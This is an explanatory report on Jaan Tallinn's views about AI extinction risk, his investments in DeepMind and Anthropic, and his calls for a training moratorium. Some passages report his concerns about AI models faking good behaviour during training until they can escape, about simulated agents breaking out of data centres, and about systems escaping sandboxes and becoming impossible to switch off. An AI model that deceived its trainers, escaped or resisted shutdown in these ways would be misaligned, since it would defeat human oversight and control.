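# Jaan Tallinn's commentary on AI risk and AI labs, on X and elsewhere

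## Who is Jaan Tallinn, and what has he said on X?

Jaan Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer, investor and philanthropist. He helped build the internet-calling service Skype, and for more than a decade he has funded and promoted work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu, where he wrote his 1996 thesis on interstellar travel by warping spacetime. He had already founded a software company, Bluemoon, with two schoolmates, Ahti Heinla and Priit Kasesalu. In 1989 their game Kosmonaut became the first Estonian computer game to be sold abroad, earning them $5,000.

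Bluemoon was close to bankruptcy by 1999, and its founders took contract work at the Swedish telecoms company Tele2, where their project failed. Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, who had both worked at Tele2, then had Tallinn, at the time a stay-at-home father, develop Kazaa, a program for copying files directly between users' computers. Around 2003 the same peer-to-peer technology went into Skype. "Founding engineer", the wording in SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography on a Singapore government site, describes his role at Skype more closely than "co-founder", the usual term in headlines. Some accounts say he sold his shares in 2005, when eBay bought the company, while Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) puts the sale in 2009.

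He later co-founded two organisations that study and publicise large-scale threats to humanity. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and gave it about $200,000. In 2014 he set up the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, with Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI makes grants and lobbies governments, and it published the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development and the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

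In December 2023 SCAI listed him on the board of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and on the Board of Sponsors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. More recent summaries of his career still include the *Bulletin*, but it is unclear whether he remains on the Center for AI Safety's board. He formerly served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and the Estonian president's Academic Advisory Board.

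Tallinn also owns part of the industry he warns about. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, and he led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), a report in Estonia's Russian-language business publication Деловые ведомости, put his assets at €15.5 billion when Anthropic went public.

### Some terms

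A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model. During the run, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network does well on its training data. After the run, people can keep using the finished model even if no one trains another. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

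In a BBC interview in December 2026, Tallinn called for a moratorium on training new, more capable AI models. Existing models, including chatbots, would stay in use.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The term is broader than "extinction", the word newspapers tend to use, because it also covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover control of what happens to them. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing more capable successors with little or no human help. Engineers already use AI to build AI, but this alone doesn't meet the definition because people still direct the work.

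Two more words come up often. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at practically every mental task. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

### The record on X

No posts by Tallinn can be traced on X (called Twitter until July 2023), and neither can an account that is demonstrably his. It is therefore unclear whether he posts there, or how often.

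This is only weak evidence that he has never posted. Search engines index X poorly, and a post that no journalist or newsletter writer picked up may leave no trace outside the site. Nitter and Xcancel, which let people read X without an account, partly made up for this, but both went offline after X sent legal letters in August 2026. His surname is also the name of Estonia's capital, so searches that pair "Tallinn" with "tweet" or "posted on X" also bring up results about the city.

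An X account under Tallinn's name would be weak evidence that he posts there. He is a billionaire who has publicly tied his donations to the price of a cryptocurrency, which makes him an obvious person to impersonate. A link from his own website would be good evidence that an account was real. So would a link from his account on LessWrong, a discussion forum where he has posted for years.

The absence of quoted posts is probably weak evidence that Tallinn doesn't argue about AI on X every week. Reporters readily quote very rich people's posts because it takes almost no effort, so if he did, some of those posts would likely have appeared in the press by now. When his warning about extinction made the news in December 2026, the reports traced it to the BBC interview.

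However, Tallinn was not especially famous until recently. Kahn (2020), in the *Fortune* profile *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that he had arguably done more about the threat from AI than any other technology investor, but called him much more obscure than Elon Musk. Few reporters would have been watching any X account of his then. On balance, it seems more likely than not that X isn't one of his main outlets. That guess doesn't cover occasional posts, replies in other people's threads or anything he has deleted.

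Readers can also easily mistake other people's posts for his. Posts by FLI or its president, Tegmark, are not statements by Tallinn, even where he would agree with them. Tallinn's remarks in a podcast clip date from the recording, which may be years older than the upload.

### Where his words are on record

Tallinn's writing on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and AI risk, is the closest thing to a social-media record. He posts there under his own name and almost entirely in lowercase. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced a page setting out his policies as a donor and a commitment for 2020 to 2024. He followed it with a report on each year's giving, posted on 27 April 2021, 28 April 2022, 14 May 2023, 20 May 2024 and 23 April 2025. Forum members' votes suggest growing interest. The reports posted in 2022 and 2023 stood at 71 and 64 points, and the next two at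 203 and 227.

The last of these shows how specific he is about money. He set his minimum for 2024 at 20,000 times the lowest price that ether, a cryptocurrency, reached during the year. That price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants to end recipients, plus $2 million for administration and for software used in his philanthropy. He kept giving after the five-year pledge ended that year. In the first quarter of 2025 he made more than $4 million in grants, and he promised at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that he finances.

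Tallinn said SFF's funds had become "ridiculously contested" and announced an experiment with optional matching pledges to push applicants to raise money from other donors as well. In a comment elsewhere on the forum, he explained that SFF combines its evaluators' estimates of how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, so there is no fixed cutoff between winners and losers. He added that about half of his giving does not appear on SFF's public list of grants, so the list's total greatly understates his philanthropy.

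He also argues in the comments. Under a critical post about Anthropic's early backers, he corrected the author on which investor had bought shares in which round, then answered several people's objections to his own investment, conceding some of them. The comments are in his own words and are the kind of exchange one would look for on X, but they are about his investment and his donations. His LessWrong posts are also mostly about grants, and they discuss the price of ether in 2024 much more than why he expects AI to be dangerous.

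Tallinn talks at length on podcasts, where quotations can be checked against the recordings. The earliest long interview considered here is the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). It runs to more than an hour and covers AI, synthetic biology and what he calls unknown unknowns. Tallinn co-founded the institute, so it was unlikely to question him hard. In 2023, after the institute's pause letter, Nathan Labenz interviewed him for *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution.

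The physicist Steve Hsu has had Tallinn on his podcast, Manifold, twice, first in an episode titled *Jaan Tallinn*, apparently from 2024, and again in one that seems to be from 2026. The later episode spends about three and a half minutes on its opening chapter, about current levels of risk, and 33 on the global AI race, which gives some idea of what occupies him now.

He also signed three short public texts: FLI's pause letter of March 2023, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk of May 2023, and FLI's superintelligence statement of October 2025. His signature is good evidence that he agreed with each text but not that he chose its wording, even for the two from FLI, which he co-founded.

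Press reports need the most care because some are second- or third-hand. For example, Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) covered the December 2026 BBC interview by relying on ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, which was citing the BBC. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026), also about the interview, came out the same day and was credited to both the paper and the Belgian news agency Belga.

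The two paraphrases differ slightly. Daily Baltic says humanity could face extinction "in the coming years" if AI slips beyond human control, while The Brussels Times says this could happen "within a few years" unless governments act to control AI. The second version gives a tighter timeframe and makes the danger depend on whether governments act. Tallinn may well believe both. But both phrases are journalists' wording, so a post on X that put either in quotation marks under his name would misattribute it.

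## Why does he think AI could end in human extinction?

Tallinn thinks that companies are on course to build AI systems more capable than people, that nobody knows how to choose the goals of such systems, and that humanity would probably not survive losing control to them. He made this case at length in two interviews. He spoke to Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution around 12 April 2023, and the Future of Life Institute re-released that interview as *Special* (2023) on 6 July. He spoke to Steve Hsu in late April 2026 for Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026), which came out on 21 May.

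The lack of traceable posts on X may simply mean that Tallinn doesn't use it. In the 2026 interview, after calling Elon Musk's apparent addiction to social media unhealthy, he said, "I'm not on Twitter." That is good evidence that he wasn't on X in spring 2026, though he didn't say whether he had ever had an account.

He argues that humans run the planet because they are its most capable species. He told Labenz that chimpanzees have no say in what happens next, and he expects people to end up in the same position because AI will probably not stop at human level. He considers it an illusion that robots will get smarter until they become conscious and join society, because a system can be extremely competent without being anything like a person. He also describes using AI as delegation, a theme he discussed with the Future of Life Institute in 2021. A manager who delegates a decision gives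 up some control over the outcome, and people are now delegating to something that isn't human.

### Training without insight

Tallinn told Labenz that AI research had moved towards methods people understand less and less. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed experts and wrote their rules into software by hand. Later, researchers trained networks on examples people had labelled. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of mostly unlabelled text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. He calls this "summon and tame", meaning that a lab spends hundreds of millions of dollars producing a mind it can't control, examines it, and then tries to make it behave.

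He thinks taming a model is unreliable because developers can select it only for how it acts. Many different sets of motives could produce the same good behaviour, so in his words training picks "essentially random minds" from among those that behave as required. He compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them drives that happened to work in the ancestral environment. People today often follow those drives without having more children. He is most afraid of a model that realises it is in training and plays along until it can escape.

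The comparison with evolution is good evidence that selecting on results can produce unintended goals, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens in AI or how bad the goals would be. Training isn't a random draw, because the learning method favours some solutions over others and the models learn from human writing. Tallinn gave no argument that most of the minds that pass the test would be dangerous.

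Labenz suggested that the world had been lucky to get language models, which are slow and "soft", instead of the fast game-playing systems DeepMind had been known for. Tallinn agreed that slowness helped but called the advantage temporary, because human brains show that thinking can be more efficient and language models might go on to develop another kind of AI. Labenz also described an experiment in which researchers used human preferences from the start of training, so that the model never became quite so alien. Tallinn replied that this would not guarantee safety in the long run but might make the next generation less risky.

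In a shorter Manifold interview, published on 2 May 2024, Tallinn said that a model might become dangerous before anyone had tested it, during pre-training, the months-long first stage in which it learns to predict text. That text includes detailed information about insecure computer systems, along with passages that could prompt a model to simulate an agent that tries to break into them. When Hsu objected that AI had no motive to leave its data centre, Tallinn distinguished a model from the characters it simulates. A chatbot that writes a dialogue between two agents has to work out what each would think, and one of those agents could want to escape even if the model itself wants nothing.

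When Hsu asked what would make such a motive last, Tallinn said he was "totally speculating" and fell back on saying that nobody could guarantee it wasn't happening. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to investigate, but it gives little indication of how likely the event is. He suggested checking how many steps in a row a simulated state can develop during pre-training. An agent that exists for only a few steps would have little opportunity to plan an escape.

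His stronger answer to the question of motive is that people will give AI harmful goals. Tallinn told Labenz that critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun had argued that nobody would be stupid enough to give AI bad goals or an instinct for self-preservation. By then somebody had already built ChaosGPT, an agent deliberately given destructive goals. It was harmless because the underlying model was weak, and Tallinn thought the same experiment with a "GPT-6" might not be safe.

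### AI that builds AI

When Labenz asked which threshold worried him most, Tallinn chose AI's ability to develop AI, though Labenz had expected him to say deception. Once AI can develop better AI than any human researcher can, he said, the most capable systems on the planet will appear without human help and possibly without any human being consulted. He distinguished this from using AI to supervise AI, as Anthropic does in its "constitutional AI" method, where one system constrains another. In another interview from 2023, which Chace summarises in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, Tallinn asked how likely it was that GPT-5, and not people, would develop GPT-6.

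By 2026 he had more everyday examples. Coding agents were writing the software that labs use to train the next generation of AI, and he had heard that chip designers were relying on AI more and more. He asked Hsu's audience to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another until it replaces its chief executive. No people are left at the company, which carries on developing AI as before. He said competition pushes labs in this direction because each wants to use its AI's abilities in its own research.

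The thought experiment is a good answer to people who can't picture software improving itself, since no single program has to rewrite its own code, but it doesn't settle whether progress would then run away. Tallinn told Hsu that any process that feeds back into its own speed will grow exponentially, as a virus does, and Daily Baltic attributes a similar claim to him in December 2026. This is true only if capability grows at a rate proportional to itself. If the rate is proportional to the square root of capability, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth continues but falls further behind an exponential over time. If the rate is proportional to the square of capability, growth is faster than exponential.

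Coding agents and AI-assisted chip design show that the feedback exists, but they don't show which of these cases applies. Slow physical steps such as manufacturing chips could also slow the process. Tallinn recognises this, but says that a system in a data centre might eventually improve itself without waiting for new hardware, which would make the loop much faster.

### AI that no longer needs people

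In the 2026 Manifold interview, Tallinn said his main argument was that AI might stop needing humans. He calls such a system self-sustaining, meaning it can build its own infrastructure and improve itself. Hsu asked for a scenario in which an AI escapes from a lab and copies itself around the world. Tallinn declined to give a detailed one, because every added detail makes a story less likely, but said that existing systems had already escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments) in several cases. Hsu described escaped AIs living unnoticed on a fraction of the world's computers, and Tallinn replied that roughly half of all computing power was already used for AI, mostly to train new models.

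In the scenario he did offer, companies replace people wherever people slow things down. Robots build the data centres, then AI and robots guard them in place of human police and armies, and people can no longer stop the construction. Data centres take over farmland, because AI has no use for agriculture or healthcare. People who have lost their jobs matter less to the economy, which makes it more worthwhile to replace the rest. In the end people might starve. Tallinn said this story was probably not very likely, because it had too many steps, but that it was easy to understand.

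Hsu raised the objection that people can always switch a machine off. Tallinn answered that the world had tried to "pull the plug" on COVID and the virus was still around. In his view, anything that can sustain itself is much harder to stop, and people can still switch AI off only because it can't yet maintain its own infrastructure.

That reply depends on AI becoming self-sufficient in the physical world, which seems the most demanding step in the argument. A virus copies itself with machinery in its host's cells, but an AI without people would need to run power stations, mines and chip factories, or find substitutes for them. Tallinn thinks economic pressure will remove people from these jobs unless governments resist it, but he gave no estimate of how long this would take. He also thinks resistance can work, and pointed out that the world mostly didn't pursue human cloning, even though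 it could presumably have been profitable.

Hsu asked whether an AI might get resources by hacking, trading or mining Bitcoin. Tallinn said yes, but that a sufficiently capable system might not need the human economy at all, just as people don't trade with ants or rabbits. This is also why he expects people not to survive. An AI could wipe people out without hating them, as humans have done to many other species. He told Labenz that AI might take the solar system apart "down to the atom levels" and rebuild it.

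However, people could lose control without dying out. The chimpanzees in Tallinn's own comparison have no control over the future, but they still exist. For loss of control to lead to extinction, AI systems would have to want nearly all the land and materials that people depend on, and care too little about people to leave them even a small share. Tallinn doesn't give much argument for this in either interview. He did mention a possibility that points the other way. The first system able to do massive damage might be only barely able to do it and might act too early, so events could unfold very differently from what the theory predicts.

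### His probabilities and timelines

Tallinn's only estimate of the risk per generation of models comes from the Labenz interview. Asked for the odds of catastrophe over the next 2, 5 or 10 years, he instead put the risk of a life-ending disaster at "1 to 50% per generation, per 10x-ing of compute". A generation here means a model trained with ten times the computing power of the one before, a step he said labs were taking every 6 to 18 months. He took the geometric mean of his two figures, about 7%, and guessed that labs could manage five or six more such steps. He concluded that by then "we are more likely dead than not."

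That doesn't follow from 7%. At 7% per step, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, over five steps and about 35% over six. It passes 50% only at the tenth step. The choice of average makes a large difference. The ordinary mean of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, which gives about 77% over five steps. "More likely dead than not" seems best read as his overall judgement. At the pace he described, the five or six steps would end between late 2025 and spring 2032.

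Small risks do add up in this way. As a hypothetical example, if each of ten training runs carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Real runs are probably not independent, since successive models share methods and data. If a single hidden fact decided whether all ten runs were safe, the total risk could be as low as 1%. The risk may also rise from run to run as models become more capable.

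Labenz asked whether the world had just survived a 7% risk in the training of GPT-4. Tallinn admitted that hindsight made him want to say no, but thought that, given what he knew beforehand, it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1%. The model generations since then that caused no disaster are evidence against the top of his range. If the risk were 50% each time, the chance of three in a row without disaster would be only one in eight.

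The campaign site Moratorium AI quotes Tallinn as saying that he hadn't met anyone in AI labs who put the risk from a large-scale experiment at "less than 1% of blowing up the planet". The quotation has no clear date or original source. Even if it is accurate, it describes only the people he had met and isn't a survey of lab employees.

His other forecasts in 2023 were conditional. He told Labenz that if the world couldn't constrain and slow the largest training runs, "we're just going to die", and called this "my fairly confident prediction". He also compared humanity to a cancer patient with a bad prognosis who might still recover.

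In April 2026 he said his timelines were highly uncertain but "probably years, not decades". He wasn't 90% sure of any particular claim and mostly deferred to *AI 2027*, a forecasting report he had supported. He would bet that the current design of language models was enough to reach human-level AI and beyond, though he allowed that it might not be.

An interviewer on the same episode asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He preferred not to give a number, partly to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy. But if he stopped working on AI risk and spent his time dancing, he said, "We are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something." One person's retirement would presumably change the odds only a little, so his actual estimate may not be far below 80%, unless he thinks his own work matters more than that.

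He also didn't define "doomed". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use p(doom) to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Estimates range from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's view that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab. Tallinn's range of 1 to 50% seems to reflect the same kind of uncertainty.

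The 80% figure doesn't show that he became more pessimistic after 2023, because it measures something different from his 7% per generation. The danger he emphasizes changed more clearly. In 2023 he treated each large training run as a gamble with everyone's lives. By 2026 he was talking mostly about an economy that gradually stops needing people, a slower process that leaves more time to intervene. His BBC warning that December, as The Brussels Times reported it, was more urgent again.

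## What does he say about the AI labs, and why did he invest in them?

Tallinn thinks that most people running the big labs understand the danger, and that competition keeps them from acting on it. He invested in several labs hoping to influence them, and by 2023 he had concluded that this hadn't worked.

### The race

In April 2026 he told Manifold that the leading AI companies were in a "cutthroat" race. He said a lab with a capable model had to release it as fast as possible to bring in the revenue and investment that pay for the next one, so the companies "don't really have much free will".

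He doesn't think any lab could fix this by stopping on its own, because the others would carry on without it. According to Tallinn, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, once planned to build a large lead and then use it to make AI safe. That plan stopped working when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI entered the field, since people and ideas move between companies and nobody stays far ahead. A lab with a three-month lead could stop for only about three months before its nearest rival caught up.

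This is a good reason to doubt that one lab can end the race, but it does less to justify going at full speed. When Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, a very capable new model, Tallinn called it the first serious case of a lab restraining itself and hoped it would take some pressure off the others. If he is right, labs do have some room to slow down alone. However, delaying a release is probably easier than other kinds of restraint, because the company can still use the model internally and go on training its successor.

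He put spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, at roughly $1 trillion a year, and spending on AI safety at less than $1 billion. Hsu recalled that on an earlier episode Tallinn had put spending on improving capabilities at $100 billion or more. The ratio of more than 1,000 to 1 is rough, and the gap in people is likely much smaller, because data centres and electricity make up much of the larger number, while safety spending presumably goes mostly on salaries. Tallinn also said it was hard to decide what counts as safety work, and that much of the technical research by people worried about AI had ended up making AI more capable.

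Hsu then brought up the "techno-capital" loop, which the philosopher Nick Land wrote about in the 1990s. In Land's account, capital pays for new technology, the technology attracts more capital, and the loop eventually produces superintelligence, whatever any one executive wants. Tallinn said he liked a line of Land's, which he remembered only roughly, about a future AI civilisation reaching back through capitalism to create itself, and he thought this was happening now.

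The line is a fair description of the incentives, though it can't be literally true. Investors pay today for machines they expect to be valuable later, and their money makes those machines more likely to exist. Anthropic's fundraising fits this pattern. In April 2023, Labenz asked Tallinn on The Cognitive Revolution about a leaked document in which the company reportedly planned to raise about $5 billion and spend $1 billion training its next model. Tallinn said that, if accurate, it was strong evidence of a race between American companies "that is going to get us killed". Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market in November 2026, which is about 16 times the amount in the leaked plan.

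Tallinn doesn't think the loop is unstoppable. He pointed out that people worked hard to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the world has muddled through so far. Nuclear weapons were arguably an easier case, because private investors weren't competing to sell them.

### The people and the labs

Tallinn is fairly generous about the labs' leaders. In 2023 he told Labenz that the world was lucky that everyone at the frontier took the risks seriously enough not to dismiss them. He praised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for being explicit about the dangers. But he wasn't sure how much this awareness constrained the companies, which he called "nonhuman optimization engines" with incentives of their own. He noticed that when labs talked about needing to coordinate or pause, they never said when.

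By 2026 Tallinn had two explanations for why a lab's leader might acknowledge the risk of extinction. One was that the leader believes the risk is real, and Tallinn was "pretty sure" that many do. The other was that acknowledging it helps with hiring. Many good researchers understand that AI could get out of hand, he said, so a boss who dismisses the problem has less authority with them. He took the billions that Mark Zuckerberg spent on recruiting for Meta as some evidence that dismissing the risk makes hiring more expensive. This is weak evidence, since a company trying to catch up would have to pay more anyway.

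When Hsu asked whether some people at the labs would welcome AI replacing humanity, Tallinn said it was reasonable to assume that 10% to 15% would. He added that a fairly well-known AI researcher had once told him humans were a "disposable species". The percentage is a guess, and one conversation is weak evidence for it.

His views on individual labs depend partly on how well he knows them. He became involved with DeepMind by walking up to Hassabis at a conference, and later became a board member and a friend. In 2023 he sympathized with DeepMind's leaders, who had to work around extra constraints because Google owned the company. In 2026 he said he had a lot of respect for Hassabis but was pretty sure that Hassabis spent much of his effort on Google's internal politics.

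Tallinn said in 2026 that OpenAI was probably "mostly a Sam show", though he didn't have much visibility there and hadn't spoken to Altman for about two years. Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos that January. When an interviewer asked why Altman hadn't talked about a pause, Tallinn said he didn't know. He had once been closer to the company. Semafor reported that he offered to fund OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Amodei, who worked there at the time, but never put money in.

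He rates Anthropic highest. He told Semafor in 2023 that it was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen, and that it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. In 2026 he said it was probably more consensus-based than its rivals because its seven co-founders had been fairly equal from the start. But he told Labenz that a lab's safety culture was secondary to the risk its training runs impose on everyone.

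Anthropic justifies training frontier models by arguing that some abilities appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers need access to those systems to make them safe. Tallinn said this made a lot of sense, but he worried about how many generations a lab could train this way before something went wrong during training itself. He didn't think people were giving the trade-off enough thought.

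The answer depends heavily on what other labs would do. Suppose rivals will train five more models, each with a 2% risk of disaster, for a total risk of about 9.6%. If Anthropic trains one model at the same 2% risk, and what it learns halves the risk of the other five, the total falls to about 6.8%. But if the rivals would have stopped had Anthropic stopped, Anthropic's model raises the risk from zero to 2%. Labenz made a similar point, and Tallinn agreed that race pressure was one explanation that fitted the evidence. He called it the charitable explanation, and said the alternative was that the labs were "apocalyptic death cults".

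In 2023 he preferred the approach of Conjecture, a London company that aimed to build more predictable systems by combining less capable models, without training the most advanced models. He was also an investor in Conjecture, so he had a financial interest in recommending it.

### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn told Semafor that his investment philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". By then he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, most of which were not frontier labs. He told Labenz that he invested in companies doing fundamental AI research to have some influence over them, not to make money. He worried about speeding them up, so he tried to avoid being a majority investor and to put in just enough to have a voice.

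His pitch to founders was that he was investing his own money and had no boss. If they felt uneasy about a defence contract, for example, he wouldn't push them to take it. Venture capitalists find it harder to give up profits because they manage other people's money.

Whether an investment displaces other money depends on how much other investors have offered. Suppose a lab wants to raise $100 million and other investors have offered $150 million. If Tallinn gets $10 million of the round, the lab still raises $100 million and can buy as many chips as it could have without him. His investment changes only who owns the shares, and therefore who has influence and gets the profits. But if other investors have offered only $60 million and the lab needs $70 million to get started, his $10 million lets it start.

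Anthropic's first big round, in 2021, is the hardest case for his philosophy because he led it. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and commits early, which gives others the confidence to join, so his effect may have been larger than the amount he invested. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists the other participants in the $124 million round on its Anthropic page. They included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, either of whom could presumably have paid for much more of it. This suggests that Anthropic would have found the money without Tallinn, though perhaps later or on worse terms. But Moskovitz was already a major funder of AI safety work, so if Tallinn did displace other investors, they may have cared about safety too.

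Accounts of how the deal began also differ. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei immediately after hearing that he was leaving OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows whether the round had more willing investors than it needed.

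Tallinn had doubts about the investment. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race. He invested again in the next round, when Sam Bankman-Fried led a $580 million raise. The displacement argument is probably stronger for that round, because Anthropic was already operating and had another lead investor.

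In April 2023, Tallinn said "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded hadn't signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and he complained of a "dissonance" between their private concern and their public reluctance to act. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Refusing to sign one letter is weak evidence that an investor has no influence, but Tallinn's comments in 2026 also suggest he had little. He said that he had no direct role in the Mythos delay, that each stakeholder had less of a voice as Anthropic grew, and that events moved too fast for him to follow from outside the Bay Area. He didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

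This weakens the original case for investing. If the influence gained by displacing other investors turns out to be small, the main benefit left is that the profits go to someone who may spend them on reducing the risk.

### His stake and the conflict of interest

Those profits are now very large. Faisal's *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (2026) put the stake at about $18 billion on 6 December 2026, describing the figure only as reported. On the day of the listing, 19 November, Деловые ведомости noted that its sister paper Äripäev had estimated his whole fortune at €10.3 billion a few months earlier, about a third less than the new estimate. Cameron gives Anthropic's value at the end of the first day as $1.27 trillion, so an $18 billion stake would be roughly 1.4% of the company, a small share for someone hoping to steer it.

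It is unclear what he will do with the money. He told Labenz in 2023 that he could walk away from profits if that did good, but he was describing how he invests in general, not promising to give the stake away. His 2024 grants of $51 million were less than 0.3% of $18 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because he couldn't easily have sold the shares before the listing, but it shows how much his giving could grow.

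Critics in the LessWrong exchange about Anthropic's early backers objected that Tallinn helped to start one of the companies he now warns about, and that he gets richer as it succeeds. People may have made the same complaint on X, but no such post can be traced. An interviewer on the 2026 Manifold episode asked whether it was tricky to be both an investor in frontier labs and a campaigner against the risks. Tallinn answered "a little bit" and said he had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw it as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute.

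Turning down the seat reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. He still owned the shares, and in 2023 he was a board observer, a role that normally lets someone attend meetings without voting. Semafor reported that he also argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his concerns. His position at Anthropic also kept him from speaking freely about the race when Labenz asked about the leaked fundraising plan. Tallinn said he couldn't comment on its accuracy because he was an investor and observer.

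If the $18 billion figure for his stake reflects a share price near the first-day close of $97.17, Tallinn owns about 185 million shares. Each one-dollar move in the price would then change his wealth by more than three times what he granted in 2024. He said in 2026 that some people dismiss AI risk because their finances depend on not understanding it, and the same pressure probably affects him at least somewhat.

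Still, there is little sign that the money has softened his main message. In 2023 he called Anthropic the most careful lab but said he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems. After the listing he called for a moratorium on training new models, and The Brussels Times reported that he saw progress in the Trump administration's decision to block the release of an advanced Anthropic model. An investor protecting his shares would be unlikely to welcome that decision. His call for a moratorium is weaker evidence, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, save on training costs and no longer risk being overtaken.

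The conflict seems more likely to affect how he compares the labs. He has known Anthropic's leaders for years and has had better access to Anthropic than to OpenAI. He said in 2026 that he didn't find it hard to stay friendly with people at the labs, because he worries about AI intellectually but not intuitively. His high opinion of Anthropic's safety culture may well be right, but it deserves less weight than his criticisms of the company, which go against his friendships and financial interests.

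## What does he want governments to do, and how do others answer?

Tallinn wants governments to stop companies from training more capable AI models until people know how to make them safe. In March 2023 he signed a letter to request a six-month pause, and by December 2026 he was calling for a moratorium with no announced end date. In the main replies, people accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that any one government could stop it.

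### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The pause would not have stopped people from using GPT-4 or working on less powerful systems.

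The letter called for labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with independent experts checking that labs followed them. OpenAI had written that labs might at some point need outside review before training future systems. The letter responded, "That point is now." Tallinn made a similar argument on The Cognitive Revolution that April, defending a pause by complaining that labs never said when they would coordinate.

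By Tallinn's own figure of 6 to 18 months per generation of models, the six-month pause would have delayed progress by between a third of a generation and a whole one. A delay doesn't make the next model safer unless people use the time well, and six months isn't long to write safety rules, find auditors and get rival companies to accept both.

The threshold "more powerful than GPT-4" was also hard to apply, since a lab can't be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained the model. A workable rule would probably have had to limit computing power instead. No frontier lab announced a pause in response.

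### The 2025 superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement, which Tallinn also signed. It is a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

A six-month pause ends by itself unless someone extends it, while the prohibition would stay in force until supporters of superintelligence had met both conditions. But the statement sets no test for either condition, so it's unclear how many scientists could disagree before the consensus stopped being broad, or which country's public has to agree. It also doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, though enforcement would presumably require governments.

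Unlike the 2023 letter, it would let labs keep training more capable models as long as they stayed below superintelligence, and they might not know where that line was until they had crossed it. If Tallinn is right that a model could become dangerous during training, a rule about training protects people better than a rule about the finished product. He asked for a rule about training a year later.

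### The BBC interview

Tallinn spoke to Laura Kuenssberg for her Sunday BBC programme. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports that a clip was released on Saturday 5 December, with the full interview due the next day. Much of the foreign coverage came out that Saturday, before the full interview.

According to The Brussels Times, the question to Tallinn was about the consequences if nobody acts to keep AI under human control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes his answer, which made headlines, as "extinction in the next few years". International Business Times has this wording in its headline but "human extinction in a few years" in its text.

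The condition in Tallinn's warning matters much more than the wording. For example, someone might think that extinction is 90% likely if governments do nothing, that governments have a 60% chance of acting, and that acting would remove the risk. That person's overall estimate would be 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, but a headline that omitted the condition would make the estimate sound like 90%. Tallinn gave a similar conditional warning in 2023, so the main change is that he now includes a timeframe of a few years.

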